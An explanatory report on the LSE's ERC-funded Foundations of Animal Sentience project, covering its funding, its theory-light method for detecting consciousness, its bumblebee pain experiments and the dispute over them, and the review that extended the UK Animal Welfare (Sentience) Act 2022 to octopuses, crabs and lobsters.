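# The Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT) project: founding, funding and aims

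## How did the project come about, and who paid for it?

Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT) was a research project about which animals can feel and how researchers could find out. The philosopher Jonathan Birch led it at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) from January 2020 to December 2024. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, paid for it with a Starting Grant of just under €1.5 million. Birch's team combined philosophical work on consciousness with experiments on bees. During the same years, a government review led by Birch helped bring octopuses, crabs and lobsters under a British animal welfare act.

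### What "sentience" means

In its broad sense, sentience is the capacity to feel. LSE's *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)* explains that the narrower sense covers only feelings that are positive or negative, such as pain, pleasure, boredom, anxiety and joy. An animal that experienced colours and sounds but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be sentient only in the broad sense.

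Both senses involve subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be in the state. A thermostat responds to heat, but few people think it feels warmth. The grant's official summary, in *The inner lives of animals* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, stays close to the broad sense. It defines sentience as an animal's subjective experience of the world and of its own body.

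Welfare law mostly concerns the narrower sense of sentience, since suffering requires feelings that are bad for the animal. But even sentience in this sense shows only that people owe an animal some moral consideration, according to Susana Monsó, a philosopher in Vienna who works on animal minds. She said in the European Commission's *How does it feel to be a bee?*, an article from the project's early phase, that people need to know an animal's particular interests before they can work out how to treat it.

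### The dispute over fish, octopuses, crabs and insects

By the late 2010s most researchers accepted that many other mammals have experiences of some kind, but they disagreed about fish and about invertebrates such as octopuses, crabs and bees. In 2010 the EU had included cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) alongside vertebrates in its directive on animals used in science, which led to further argument about crustaceans, fish and insects. The debate could be heated. In 2018 Birch published a commentary on "Fish sentience denial: muddying the waters", an article by Sneddon and colleagues.

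More observations of the animals could not settle the matter, because researchers also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Some thought that insects are conscious. Others, according to the European Commission article, saw insects as "natural zombies" that can do clever things, as robots can, without experiencing anything. Both sides could accept the same finding about how well a bee learns and draw opposite conclusions from it.

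Pain raised a similar difficulty. When an animal pulls away from something harmful, the movement alone isn't enough to tell whether the animal is in pain or showing an unconscious reflex.

Brain anatomy provides evidence of sentience in monkeys and apes, whose brains resemble human ones. Birch pointed out that it can't do so for octopuses because their brains are organised so differently. Donald Broom, an emeritus animal welfare scientist at Cambridge who took no part in ASENT's funded work, complained of a prejudice that only a humanlike brain can support cognitive ability, and cited jumping spiders, ants and cleaner wrasse as counterexamples. These examples are evidence against that prejudice, but weaker evidence against the zombie view, whose defenders already accept that insects are cognitively sophisticated.

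Researchers had no settled theory of consciousness they could use to decide which facts to look for. Some theories imply that every living thing has experiences to some degree, while others seem to restrict them to humans, and Birch saw "nothing even close to agreement" among them. Anyone who began by choosing a theory would therefore have largely decided in advance whether crabs and bees have experiences.

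When LSE announced the award, it described the field as "plagued by deep foundational issues" about both the nature of sentience and the criteria for attributing it. Birch proposed to work on the criteria themselves, and promised outputs ranging from a conceptual framework to experimental tests on bees.

The project also had practical importance, because whether animals are sentient and feel pain can determine whether the law protects them. Penny Hawkins, who headed the animals-in-science department at the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), welcomed the project for that reason. She also warned that recognition as sentient is no "golden ticket", because political and economic considerations can still come first.

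### How Birch came to the subject

Birch came to animal sentience from evolutionary theory. He took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge and stayed for a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, which he completed in 2013. His thesis was on kin selection, in which evolution can favour an animal that helps its relatives, even when helping lowers its own chances of surviving or reproducing, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. After a junior research fellowship at Christ's College, Cambridge, he joined the LSE in 2014. That year, he notes in a short biography, he was one of four UK philosophers to win a Philip Leverhulme Prize, which rewards researchers whose work has already drawn international attention. The prize brought £100,000 over three years, according to his online CV (Birch 2024). His first book, *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, came out in 2017.

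Social insects connect this work to ASENT. In an interview with Falling Walls, a science foundation, Birch described becoming fascinated by bees, ants, wasps and termites, which sustain far higher levels of cooperation than humans do, despite having much smaller brains. He began to wonder whether a small brain that can support such rich behaviour might also support some form of sentience in the individual insect. Cooperation alone gives little reason to think so, because a colony can cooperate smoothly whether or not any of its members feels anything.

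Birch also gave an ethical reason for the project. He worried that people treat animals very unlike themselves as resources to use without limit. In his view, ethical limits apply as soon as there is a serious chance that an animal can suffer.

According to his CV, Birch wrote mostly about kin selection, relatedness and fitness up to 2016. In 2017 he published an article on animal sentience and the precautionary principle, which drew 20 published commentaries, and an essay for the magazine *Aeon* arguing that crabs and lobsters deserve protection from being cooked alive. The commentary on fish followed in 2018. When the ERC chose him in 2019, he had been arguing in public about these animals for about two years.

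### The Starting Grant

The European Research Council (ERC) announced the winners of its 2019 Starting Grants (call ERC-2019-STG) on 3 September 2019. According to its *EU awards grants worth €621 million to early-career researchers* (2019), 408 people won grants, a success rate of about 13%, and British institutions were to host 64 of the projects. The average award works out at about €1.52 million, so ASENT's grant (number 851145) was of ordinary size for the scheme.

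The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2019 List of Principal Investigators* (2019) puts Birch under panel SH4, in the social sciences and humanities. That year the same panel funded projects on imprecise probability and the linguistics of ancient India. Birch therefore won the grant in competition with philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists, although ASENT included experiments on insects.

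A Starting Grant supports a researcher who is setting up an independent team for the first time. The European Research Council's *ERC 2019 Programme de travail* (2018), the work programme for that year's competitions, required applicants to have a first doctorate awarded between 1 January 2012 and 31 December 2016. The grant paid up to €1.5 million over five years, with a possible supplement for costs such as major equipment, and the winner had to spend at least half of their working time on the project.

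Consolidator Grants are for researchers at a later career stage, who may already have a team. In the 2019 round, applicants needed a doctorate from 2007 to 2011 and could receive up to €2 million over five years. The ERC ran a separate competition for these grants and announced the winners three months after the Starting Grant winners, in *ERC awards over €600 million to Europe's top researchers* (2019). Birch received his doctorate in 2013, which put him within the Starting Grant window but too late for the Consolidator one. Descriptions of ASENT as a Consolidator project that began in 2022 are wrong about both the scheme and the year.

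### Where the money went

The EU agreed to contribute up to €1,499,864 to *Foundations of Animal Sentience*, which was the project's whole budget, according to Fabio Disconzi's online copy of the EU's open data. Three institutions shared the budget.

| Institution | EU contribution | Share | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE | €1,469,188 | about 98% | Host of the grant, with Birch as leader |
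| Royal Holloway, University of London | €16,112 | about 1% | Elli Leadbeater, co-investigator |
| Queen Mary University of London | €14,563 | about 1% | Lars Chittka's bee laboratory |

The parts add up to €1 less than the total, presumably because of rounding. The LSE figure also appears in CORDIS's *Foundations of Animal Sentience*. All the sums are maximum amounts, because the ERC paid only for costs that the institutions could justify.

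These figures also include overheads. The ERC added a flat 25% to most direct costs, so around €1.2 million of the total was for the research itself. By the same calculation, the two partner universities had about €24,500 between them for direct costs over five years, which was not enough to pay a postdoctoral researcher in London for one year.

The budget split shows which institution held the money, but it is a poor guide to where people worked or how important the bee work was. Anna Lovise Einarsson, for example, joined ASENT as a research assistant and worked in Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary. In its closing summary of the project, CORDIS credits the results on bees to collaboration with that laboratory. The LSE probably paid for most of the staff, and the experiments probably relied on a laboratory that already had its own students and equipment. Under ERC rules, a Starting Grant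 normally had a single participating institution, but others could host extra team members who brought scientific value to the project.

### The end date, and Brexit

Disconzi's data give the project's dates as 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2024. Royal Holloway's entry for its share of the work, *Foundations of Animal Sentience*, has the same dates and lists the project as finished. But Birch writes "2020-25" in his CV, which could mean that the grant ran into 2025.

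The project probably did not receive an extension. Birch dates his three-year Leverhulme Prize 2015-18 and a later three-year grant 2023-26, so he seems to add the length of an award to its first year. By that method, a five-year grant starting in 2020 would end in 2025 without an extension. There is some evidence of activity after 2024. GESDA's *Simon Brown*, a profile of one of the postdocs, places his ASENT post beside the year 2025, and LSE still listed Eva Read as an ASENT doctoral student after the summer of that year. CORDIS's *Foundations of Animal Sentience* credits several papers from 2025 to the grant. But doctorates and publications often continue after the funding ends.

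Disconzi's data show the grant as signed, so they might not include an extension agreed late in the project. But CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*, written after the project finished, still describes it as lasting five years. This report therefore uses 31 December 2024 as the end date.

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, a month after ASENT began, but this does not seem to have harmed the grant. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded ASENT, and the withdrawal agreement let British institutions keep their Horizon 2020 grants until the projects ended. The LSE remained the host throughout.

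Funding was less certain for researchers at British institutions under the successor programme, Horizon Europe. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2023 List of Principal Investigators* (2023) states that winners at these institutions can take up their grants only if Britain's association agreement applies by the time of signature, or if they move to an eligible country. If Birch had won his grant in that round, he might have had to choose between keeping it and staying at the LSE.

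### The team and the bees

ASENT belonged to LSE's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science, which dates from 1990. LSE says the centre promotes research into "philosophical, methodological and foundational questions" in the sciences. In *Spotlight on Research*, Roman Frigg describes it as an independent institute with its own governing structure that works closely with the school's philosophy department. The centre hosts research projects and visiting scholars, which suited a team drawn from several disciplines.

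Birch hired philosophers who knew some science and scientists interested in philosophical questions. Heather Browning had written a doctoral thesis on measuring animal welfare and had worked as a zookeeper and animal welfare officer. Andrew Crump was a biologist whose doctorate was on how human activity affects animal cognition and emotion. Matthias Michel, a philosopher of science who had spent time in experimental psychology, studied unconscious perception, and Simon Brown worked on consciousness and memory in animals. Martyna Stachaczyk had a background in neuroscience. Browning, Crump and Michel left for academic posts at Southampton, the Royal Veterinary College and New York University respectively.

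The doctoral students also had varied interests. Eva Read, who had previously studied hunger in pregnant sows, worked on measuring well-being. Katariina Hynninen was interested in killer whale calls, and Daria Zakharova in theories of cognition. Matilda Gibbons did her doctorate in Chittka's laboratory, where she tested bumblebees for behavioural signs of pain. Outside London, the project drew on Nicky Clayton and Alexandra Schnell at Cambridge, who study cuttlefish and crows, and on Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka in Israel, who work on the evolution of consciousness.

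Birch told the European Commission that bees are sophisticated invertebrates and very good learners, and that they are much easier to experiment on than cephalopods. His team planned to study how bees respond to flashing LED lights, among other tests.

Covid delayed this. With about four years of the grant left, the team had not yet decided exactly what the tests would be. The publications listed on the project's page are consistent with a delay. Birch and his colleagues published mainly theoretical papers on consciousness and welfare in 2020 and 2021, and the first bumblebee experiment followed in 2022. But experiments usually take longer than philosophy papers, so the pandemic may explain only part of the gap.

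## What did the project promise, and what did its research deliver?

The grant description on CORDIS lists four things that ASENT would produce:

1. an account of the basic capacities involved in sentience, and a judgement about which of them make an animal a "sentience candidate", roughly one whose sentience is a realistic possibility
2. a framework for the dimensions along which sentience varies between species
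3. a scheme of experimental tests for working out a species' likely profile on those dimensions, which the team would try out on bees
4. an assessment of which dimensions matter most for an animal's welfare and ethical status

The list does not include advice to governments or changes in the law, but Birch had policy in mind early on. The 2019 advertisement *Four-year PhD Scholarship on Foundations of Animal Sentience, apply by 10 January* invited applicants to study how sentience research could affect welfare legislation. CORDIS's retrospective article on the project, which draws on an interview with Birch, says the intention was "always three-pronged": theory, experiments and impact in the world.

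### The theory-light approach

The first output required a way to look for consciousness in animals when there is no settled theory of it. Birch (2020) argued in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that both of the usual ways of doing this fail.

One way, which he called theory-heavy, is to start with a complete theory of human consciousness and apply it to animals. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. The theory has good evidence from experiments, because people can report what they saw. But no other animal has all the receiving systems that humans have, and the theory doesn't specify how many are needed for consciousness. If very few are needed, a simple robot would count as conscious.

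A rival theory, from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, places the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, and Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have used it to argue that insects are conscious. Part of Merker's evidence comes from children born with severe damage to the cortex, who can't report their experiences. Birch saw a general dilemma in that theories with fewer requirements for consciousness can apply to more animals but have weaker human evidence behind them.

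The other, theory-neutral approach is to reason from similar behaviour without relying on a theory. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that if pain causes a certain behaviour in humans, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Birch objected that we need a theory to decide what counts as such a reason. A rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid harmful stimuli even when disconnected from the brain, and a nematode worm with only 302 neurons can learn to avoid them too. Anyone who infers pain in bees but not in a severed spinal cord has to explain which differences matter.

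Birch's "theory-light" alternative assumes only that conscious perception of a stimulus facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities more than unconscious perception does. He called this the facilitation hypothesis. Most theories of consciousness are compatible with it, but it excludes the view that consciousness makes no difference to cognition and the view that its only effect is to let people report what they perceive. Someone who holds either view has no reason to accept the method's results.

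Birch suggested three abilities that might belong to the cluster, based on experiments with humans.

**Trace conditioning** is learning to connect two stimuli separated in time. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air in the eye a second later. They learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of the two stimuli and the interval. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people could learn even if a distracting task kept them from noticing the connection. Other researchers have replicated the main result, but they disagree about whether awareness also helps people learn when the stimuli overlap.

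**Rapid reversal learning** is learning a connection and then quickly learning its opposite. Eoin Travers and colleagues showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed the rule. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within a block of 100 trials, but people who perceived them only unconsciously didn't.

**Cross-modal learning** links information from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The evidence tying it to consciousness is weaker. One study suggested that information must be conscious to cross between the senses, but a later one reported that people could link names and images they had perceived unconsciously. Birch suspected that some of those people had consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name, and he judged the evidence inconclusive.

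Finding one of these abilities in a bee would prove little, because a bee might do unconsciously what humans do consciously. Finding all three would be better evidence, but it would be open to the same objection. Birch therefore proposed also using masking, which is any procedure meant to keep a stimulus out of conscious perception while the brain still processes it. With humans, experimenters often do this by showing a second image immediately after the first.

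### What a bee would have to do

Suppose an experimenter turns on a blue light, turns it off, and gives a bee sugar water six seconds later. After some training, the bee sticks out its tongue as soon as the light appears. This shows it has connected the light with food, but Clark and Squire's result concerns people who had also learned the interval. To show the same learning, the bee would have to wait and extend its tongue about six seconds after the light goes off.

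The experimenter then uses the same light in the other tasks, along with an easy one in which the light is still on when the sugar arrives. Finally, the experimenter repeats everything with a mask. If conscious perception works in bees as Birch thinks it does in humans, the results should look like this:

| Task | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Light and sugar overlap | Bee learns | Bee still learns |
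| Six-second gap | Bee learns and times its response | Bee fails |
| Blue predicts sugar, then green does instead | Bee switches quickly | Bee fails to switch quickly |
| Light goes with a scent | Bee learns | Bee fails, or learns much more slowly |

Bees can't report whether the mask has worked, but Birch argued that the pattern of results would also be evidence of this. If a single mask removed all three harder abilities but left the easy one intact, a good explanation would be that the three abilities depended on conscious perception, which the mask had blocked. If the bee failed at everything, it probably hadn't detected the light at all. If nothing changed, either the mask had failed or bees can do these tasks without consciousness.

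The pattern in the table might have another explanation. A mask might weaken the signal from the light, and a weak signal might be enough for an easy task but not a hard one, whether or not bees are conscious. The experimenter would need to rule this out, perhaps by testing bees with a dimmer light and no mask.

In 2020, researchers already had some of the results for the column without masking. Honeybees could connect a smell with sugar that arrived about five seconds later, although nobody had shown that they learned the interval. In another experiment, bumblebees waited longer before trying for a second reward when the delay was 36 seconds than when it was 6 or 12. Rapid reversal learning was well documented. Bumblebees that had learned to find food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns that they could see. But Birch knew of no evidence on masking in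 bees, and he declined to take a side on whether bees are conscious.

### Five dimensions instead of one ranking

The second output, *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020), appeared in the same year and proposed describing each species along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal consciously perceives through a given sense | How small a difference between two stimuli can it learn? |
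| Evaluative richness | How finely its experiences vary in how good or bad they feel | Will it put up with more cold for a sweeter drink? |
| Unity | How far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective | Can it do a task with one eye that it learned with the other? |
| Temporality | How far its experiences connect over time, including memories and plans | Can it prepare for a future need? |
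| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Does it use a mirror to find a mark on its own body? |

In some of these tests, pigeons could transfer what they learned from one eye to the other if they saw it in the lower front part of their visual field, but almost none could do so for the upper and side parts. Birds also lack the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's brain. Birch and his co-authors asked whether a bird might be two conscious subjects working closely together, and said that current evidence couldn't settle the question.

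A single ranking would hide differences like these. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed vision, so even perceptual richness has no overall score. A jay's experience may be less unified than an elephant's, yet jays are good at planning where to store food. To say which animal is "more conscious", one would have to decide how much planning makes up for a given loss of unity, and no experiment could determine that. Researchers can still compare species on one dimension at a time.

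The article includes profiles of elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods. Birch and colleagues called these profiles conjectures and said they couldn't yet measure all five dimensions numerically. They did not publish a profile for bees. A profile can't settle whether an animal is conscious, because it describes what the animal's experiences are like if it has any.

In *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) openly accepted this limit. They assumed that corvids are conscious and used the five dimensions, renaming some of them, to organise what is known about these birds. Their review shows that the framework is usable, but also that the evidence is patchy even for a well-studied family. They found hardly any research on how corvids weigh competing motivations. The review is weaker evidence that the framework has influenced outside researchers,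 because Browning had worked on ASENT and Clayton, another co-author, had helped to write the original article.

### Heat against sugar

The first bumblebee experiment concerned evaluative richness. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would tolerate harmful heat to get better food. (Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without pain.)

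The team tested 41 foragers from eight colonies, letting them into an arena with four feeders one at a time. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and a different colour marked each pair. The bees first fed with all four feeders at room temperature. Then the team heated the two that always held 40% to 55°C.

When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating one pair cut its share of feeding from 50% to 30%. The less sweet the other pair was, the more willing bees were to use the hot feeders. In the main analysis of 32 bees, the other pair's sweetness made more difference when the 40% feeders were hot than when they were cool (p = 0.039).

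The bees also seemed to choose from memory. On their first trip they landed on a feeder without feeding an average of 2.45 times, compared with 1.09 on their last, which suggests they had learned to choose feeders by colour or position. The trade-off therefore involved the brain and was more than a reflex. Gibbons and colleagues called this consistent with a capacity for pain, but "not a formal proof".

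Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University disputed the result in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*. They modelled how an animal might make such choices, reanalysed the data and found no support for the original conclusions. They argue that a simple mechanism can produce a trade-off. If a bee has a fixed attraction to sugar and a fixed aversion to heat, it will accept heat when the sugar is good enough, without flexibly weighing the two. Evidence of flexibility would require an interaction, meaning that the effect of heat changes with the sugar on offer. They found no such interaction when they included all 41 bees, and they found that the published result depended on a single bee, number 40.

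In their reply, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues agreed that the interaction matters but said the critics had tested the wrong statistical model. The critics' simplified model assumed that heat affects every bee the same way, whereas the original model let each bee respond differently and fitted the data much better. With the original model, the interaction remained whether the team included all 41 bees (p = 0.037) or left out bee 40 (p = 0.041). They had excluded nine bees because these hadn't shown that they could tell the sweeter feeders apart before the heating began. They also corrected the original figure of p = 0.039, which came from an earlier version of the model, to 0.033.

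The bees varied a great deal in how they responded to heat, which is a good reason to prefer the original model. But all of these p-values are fairly close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. After the reply, Read and Nityananda (2026) rejected the result again, without new data, in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*. Repeating the experiment with more bees would probably do more to settle the dispute than another analysis of the same 41.

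Gibbons and her colleagues also cited a separate memory test, in which all the feeders were unheated and held only water. The bees' preferences did not differ significantly from those they had shown with the sugar and heat present. This is weak support, because a test of only ten bees could easily have missed a difference.

### What a trade-off can show

Even if the bees did weigh heat against sugar, they may not have felt anything. Some of the clearest arguments for caution come from within ASENT. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) concluded that trade-offs are not strong evidence of sentience on their own.

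The nematode worm is again a problem, because it will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food. It is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger or it is hungry, and in some cases three neurons are enough to make the decision. Brown and Birch did not rule out that nematodes are sentient, but they thought the worm was probably just adding up attractive and repellent signals. Bees seem to do more, because they learn what an arbitrary colour stands for and use it to choose where to land.

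Brown and Birch also questioned whether pain helps animals make trade-offs at all, since it distracts people and makes it harder for them to compare their options. They described seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four involving sentience and three not, and suggested some ways to tell them apart. For instance, if pain that a bee feels now holds its attention more strongly than pain it remembers, the bee might demand more sugar while sitting on a hot feeder than when choosing from a distance.

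The most awkward gap is that the project tested bees for an ability, making trade-offs, without the evidence linking it to human consciousness that Birch's theory-light approach called for. Birch had chosen trace conditioning and the other learning tests because of evidence that consciousness makes them easier for humans. Brown and Birch were unsure whether anyone had investigated if the same is true of trade-offs.

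### Grooming a heated antenna

A second experiment tested an old claim that insects don't protect injured parts of their bodies, which some scientists have used to argue against insect pain. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested 82 bees from seven colonies. They touched one antenna of 30 bees for five seconds with a soldering iron heated to 65°C, and did the same to 28 others with an unheated iron. The remaining 24 were handled but not touched with the iron. The team filmed each bee for 25 minutes, and the people who timed its grooming didn't know which treatment it had received.

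In the first two minutes, bees in the heated group groomed the touched antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. Bees touched with the cold iron showed no significant difference (1.19 seconds against 0.55). Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna more whether or not the iron had been hot. The effect of heat was therefore brief, and it remained significant after correction for multiple tests only in the first two minutes, one of nine time periods. The researchers noted that grooming also peaks early in other invertebrates, and that stress from handling may have suppressed some of the bees' grooming.

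A sceptic could still call the grooming a reflex. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spines moved their legs roughly towards an irritated spot. Gibbons and colleagues replied that those movements weren't aimed precisely at the spot, and that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain. This makes a spinal reflex less likely, but brains also do many things unconsciously. The experiment gives stronger evidence against the old claim about insects than for pain. It also added a fifth sign of pain in bees and their relatives to the four already recorded under the eight criteria from Birch's government review.

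Chittka, whose laboratory ran both experiments, was also not certain that insects have experiences. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) thought that several lines of evidence together made some form of insect experience increasingly probable. They also warned that behaviour that looks like misery can occur without a brain, since decapitated cockroaches can develop "learned helplessness", in which an animal stops trying to escape from something unpleasant.

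### The tests that did not appear

Birch had planned somewhat different experiments. Around the start of 2021, he told the European Commission that the team would give bees several tests, including trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning. The results might then lead to similar work on other animals.

CORDIS's publication list, *Foundations of Animal Sentience*, has about 50 entries, and no title describes a test of all three abilities in bees, with or without masking. The closest is a two-page article by Crump and Birch, "Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals". The list omits Brown and Birch's article on trade-offs, which acknowledges the grant, so a test could also be missing. But a test would have been a central result of the project, and Birch and CORDIS don't mention one in their later accounts either.

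Covid may have contributed to the change of plan. Another likely reason is that Gibbons was already studying signs of pain in Chittka's laboratory, so those experiments were easier to run.

The project's final summary on CORDIS is more positive. It states that ASENT achieved its objectives, and describes its five-dimension framework as influential, its theory-light strategy as "widely adopted" and its results on bees as "groundbreaking". It also lists a precautionary framework for policy. The claim of wide adoption is hard to check. Brown and Birch cite many researchers who favour similar strategies under other names, and Birch based his own version partly on earlier work by some of them.

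The project delivered the framework of dimensions and the scheme of tests promised in the grant description. Its work on bees was narrower than promised, because the trade-off experiment addressed only one of the five dimensions and no bee profile followed. For the fourth output, the team published a good deal on welfare and ethics, including Browning's work comparing welfare between species and an article by Read and Birch on animal sentience and justice. But judging by their titles, none of the publications answers the grant description's question of which dimensions of sentience matter most, and the final summary doesn't answer it either.

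## How did the project come to shape animal welfare law?

ASENT is best known for a change in British law that resulted from a separate government contract and an argument Birch published two years before he won the ERC grant.

### The 2017 precautionary principle

In his 2017 article on animal sentience, Birch borrowed from environmental policy the idea that when there is a threat of serious harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. He thought this idea was too vague to guide lawmakers unless it specified how much evidence is enough and what they should do once they have it.

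He proposed that lawmakers treat the evidence as sufficient for a whole order of animals, such as the decapods, once sound experiments on any one of its species have shown a single credible sign of sentience, with a statistically significant result. They should then aim, he argued, to bring every animal in the order within the scope of animal protection law. One good experiment on one species of crab could therefore be enough to protect about 15,000 species. If lawmakers waited for evidence on each species, most would never qualify, because nobody would study them.

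Birch needed no laboratory or team to write this paper, because it concerned what lawmakers should do with existing evidence. It did not settle which indicators of sentience are credible, and the ERC later funded him to work on questions of that kind.

### The government's commission

Brexit put animal sentience on the political agenda. The EU's governing treaty recognises animals as sentient beings and tells member states to pay full regard to their welfare in areas such as farming and fisheries. According to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), by the UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), the government opposed attempts to copy this recognition into UK law on leaving the EU, but published its own draft bill in December 2017. The Conservative Party then promised new laws on animal sentience in its 2019 manifesto.

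In 2020 Defra commissioned a review of the evidence on cephalopods and decapods, because people were already arguing about whether the law should protect these animals. Birch won the contract with the help of LSE Consulting, the school's consultancy business. In his CV he lists the funding separately from the ERC grant, as £33,150 over six months.

The government introduced its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill on 13 May 2021, after commissioning the review but before publishing the results. At that point the Bill covered only vertebrates.

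### Eight criteria, applied to crabs

In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 300 studies. They started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had drawn up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. One required receptors for opioids, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. Another required only that the animal respond to harm much as a human would, which a reflex could satisfy.

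The team replaced these with eight criteria and gave each group of animals a confidence level on each. "Very high" meant that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant that it convinced the team despite some doubt. "Medium" meant that the team had concerns about the evidence's reliability. "Low" meant that there was little good evidence either way, so it did not count as evidence against sentience.

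These are the results for true crabs, the group that includes shore crabs and edible crabs:

| Criterion | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, which detect harmful stimuli | High | Blue crabs express genes that help other animals detect such stimuli |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Crabs have large regions of this kind |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Low | The team found no study of these particular pathways |
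| 4. Drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals alter its response to harm | Very high | Morphine weakens some crabs' defensive reaction to electric shocks |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Low | The best experiments used hermit crabs, which belong to a different group |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured body part | Very high | Crabs rub an injured claw and put less weight on it |
| 7. Learning to associate something with harm, or to avoid harm in a new way | High | Crabs hesitate to enter a chamber where they received shocks |
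| 8. Valuing painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | Very low | The team found no supporting evidence in any decapod |

The mark for learning rests mostly on experiments from Hector Maldonado's laboratory in Buenos Aires. Crabs that were shocked in a light chamber later took longer to go back into it. They might have learned to avoid the chamber, or the shocks might have made them less active or more averse to light. The laboratory therefore gave other crabs identical shocks in a dark chamber, and a day later these crabs entered the light one sooner. In a later Belfast experiment, crabs had to remember in which of two shelters they had been shocked, and only 36 out of 66 chose the safe one, which is close to chance. Birch and colleagues gave this result less weight because the task was harder.

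Crabs got a very high mark for criterion 4, but this leaves plenty of doubt about whether they feel pain, because the criterion asks only for an effect consistent with pain relief. Morphine weakened reactions to shocks in one species of crab, but seemed to make crabs of another species go limp. The team accepted that the drug might dull all responses rather than pain in particular.

The team rated the evidence of sentience by counting the criteria that each group of animals met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight meant "very strong" evidence, five or six "strong", three or four "substantial" and two "some". With fewer than two, sentience was "unknown or unlikely". True crabs met five, so the evidence for them was "strong".

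Octopuses satisfied seven criteria, including the eighth, which no other animals in the review satisfied. The evidence for the eighth came from an experiment by Robyn Crook. She injected dilute acid into an arm of each of eight octopuses and shut them in the chamber they had previously liked best. They avoided that chamber afterwards and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. Octopuses injected with salt water did neither. This is better evidence of an unpleasant feeling than a reflex would be, because the animals changed where they chose to spend time.

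### Objections to the criteria

The shorter journal version, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, appeared in 2022 with 30 commentaries and the team's responses. One commentator, the philosopher Kristin Andrews, asked whether the framework implies that all animals are sentient. Birch and colleagues had designed the criteria to be hard to meet, and thought that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly satisfy any of them. Nematode worms are a harder case because they have nociceptors and learn to avoid harm. They may therefore already satisfy two criteria, which the scheme would count as "some evidence" of sentience. Whether that makes the scheme too generous depends on how plausible the reader finds sentient nematodes.

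The criteria may also overlap. ASENT's collaborator Nicky Clayton pointed out in her foreword to the review that criteria 4 and 8 both concern painkillers. If animals that satisfy one usually satisfy the other, counting both exaggerates the evidence. Crook's single experiment also contributed to the octopus's scores on several criteria. Overlap affects the conclusion about crabs less, because they scored nothing on criterion 8.

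The count also treats all eight criteria as equal, even though the team considered the eighth particularly compelling and the first weak. They anticipated this objection, arguing that numerical weights would be arbitrary and that their scheme was a rule of thumb that still required judgement. This is reasonable, but it means the verdicts depend more on judgement than the table suggests. In the review's final chapter, for example, they call the evidence for caridean shrimps "substantial", although their table shows high confidence on only two criteria for them.

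Birch and colleagues recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, even though lobsters satisfied only three criteria and penaeid shrimps, which include the commonly farmed king prawn, only one. They argued that these differences mostly reflected which animals scientists had chosen to study, and that lawmakers already protect every mammal although much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. A law that covered crabs but not lobsters would also confuse people. This way of generalising from a few species to a whole order is close to Birch's 2017 principle.

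### What the Act does

The government published the review on 19 November 2021 and confirmed the same day that it would widen the Bill, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported. The House of Lords considered the amended Bill on 6 December, and the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law on 28 April 2022. It defines an animal as any cephalopod, any decapod and any vertebrate other than a human. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve.

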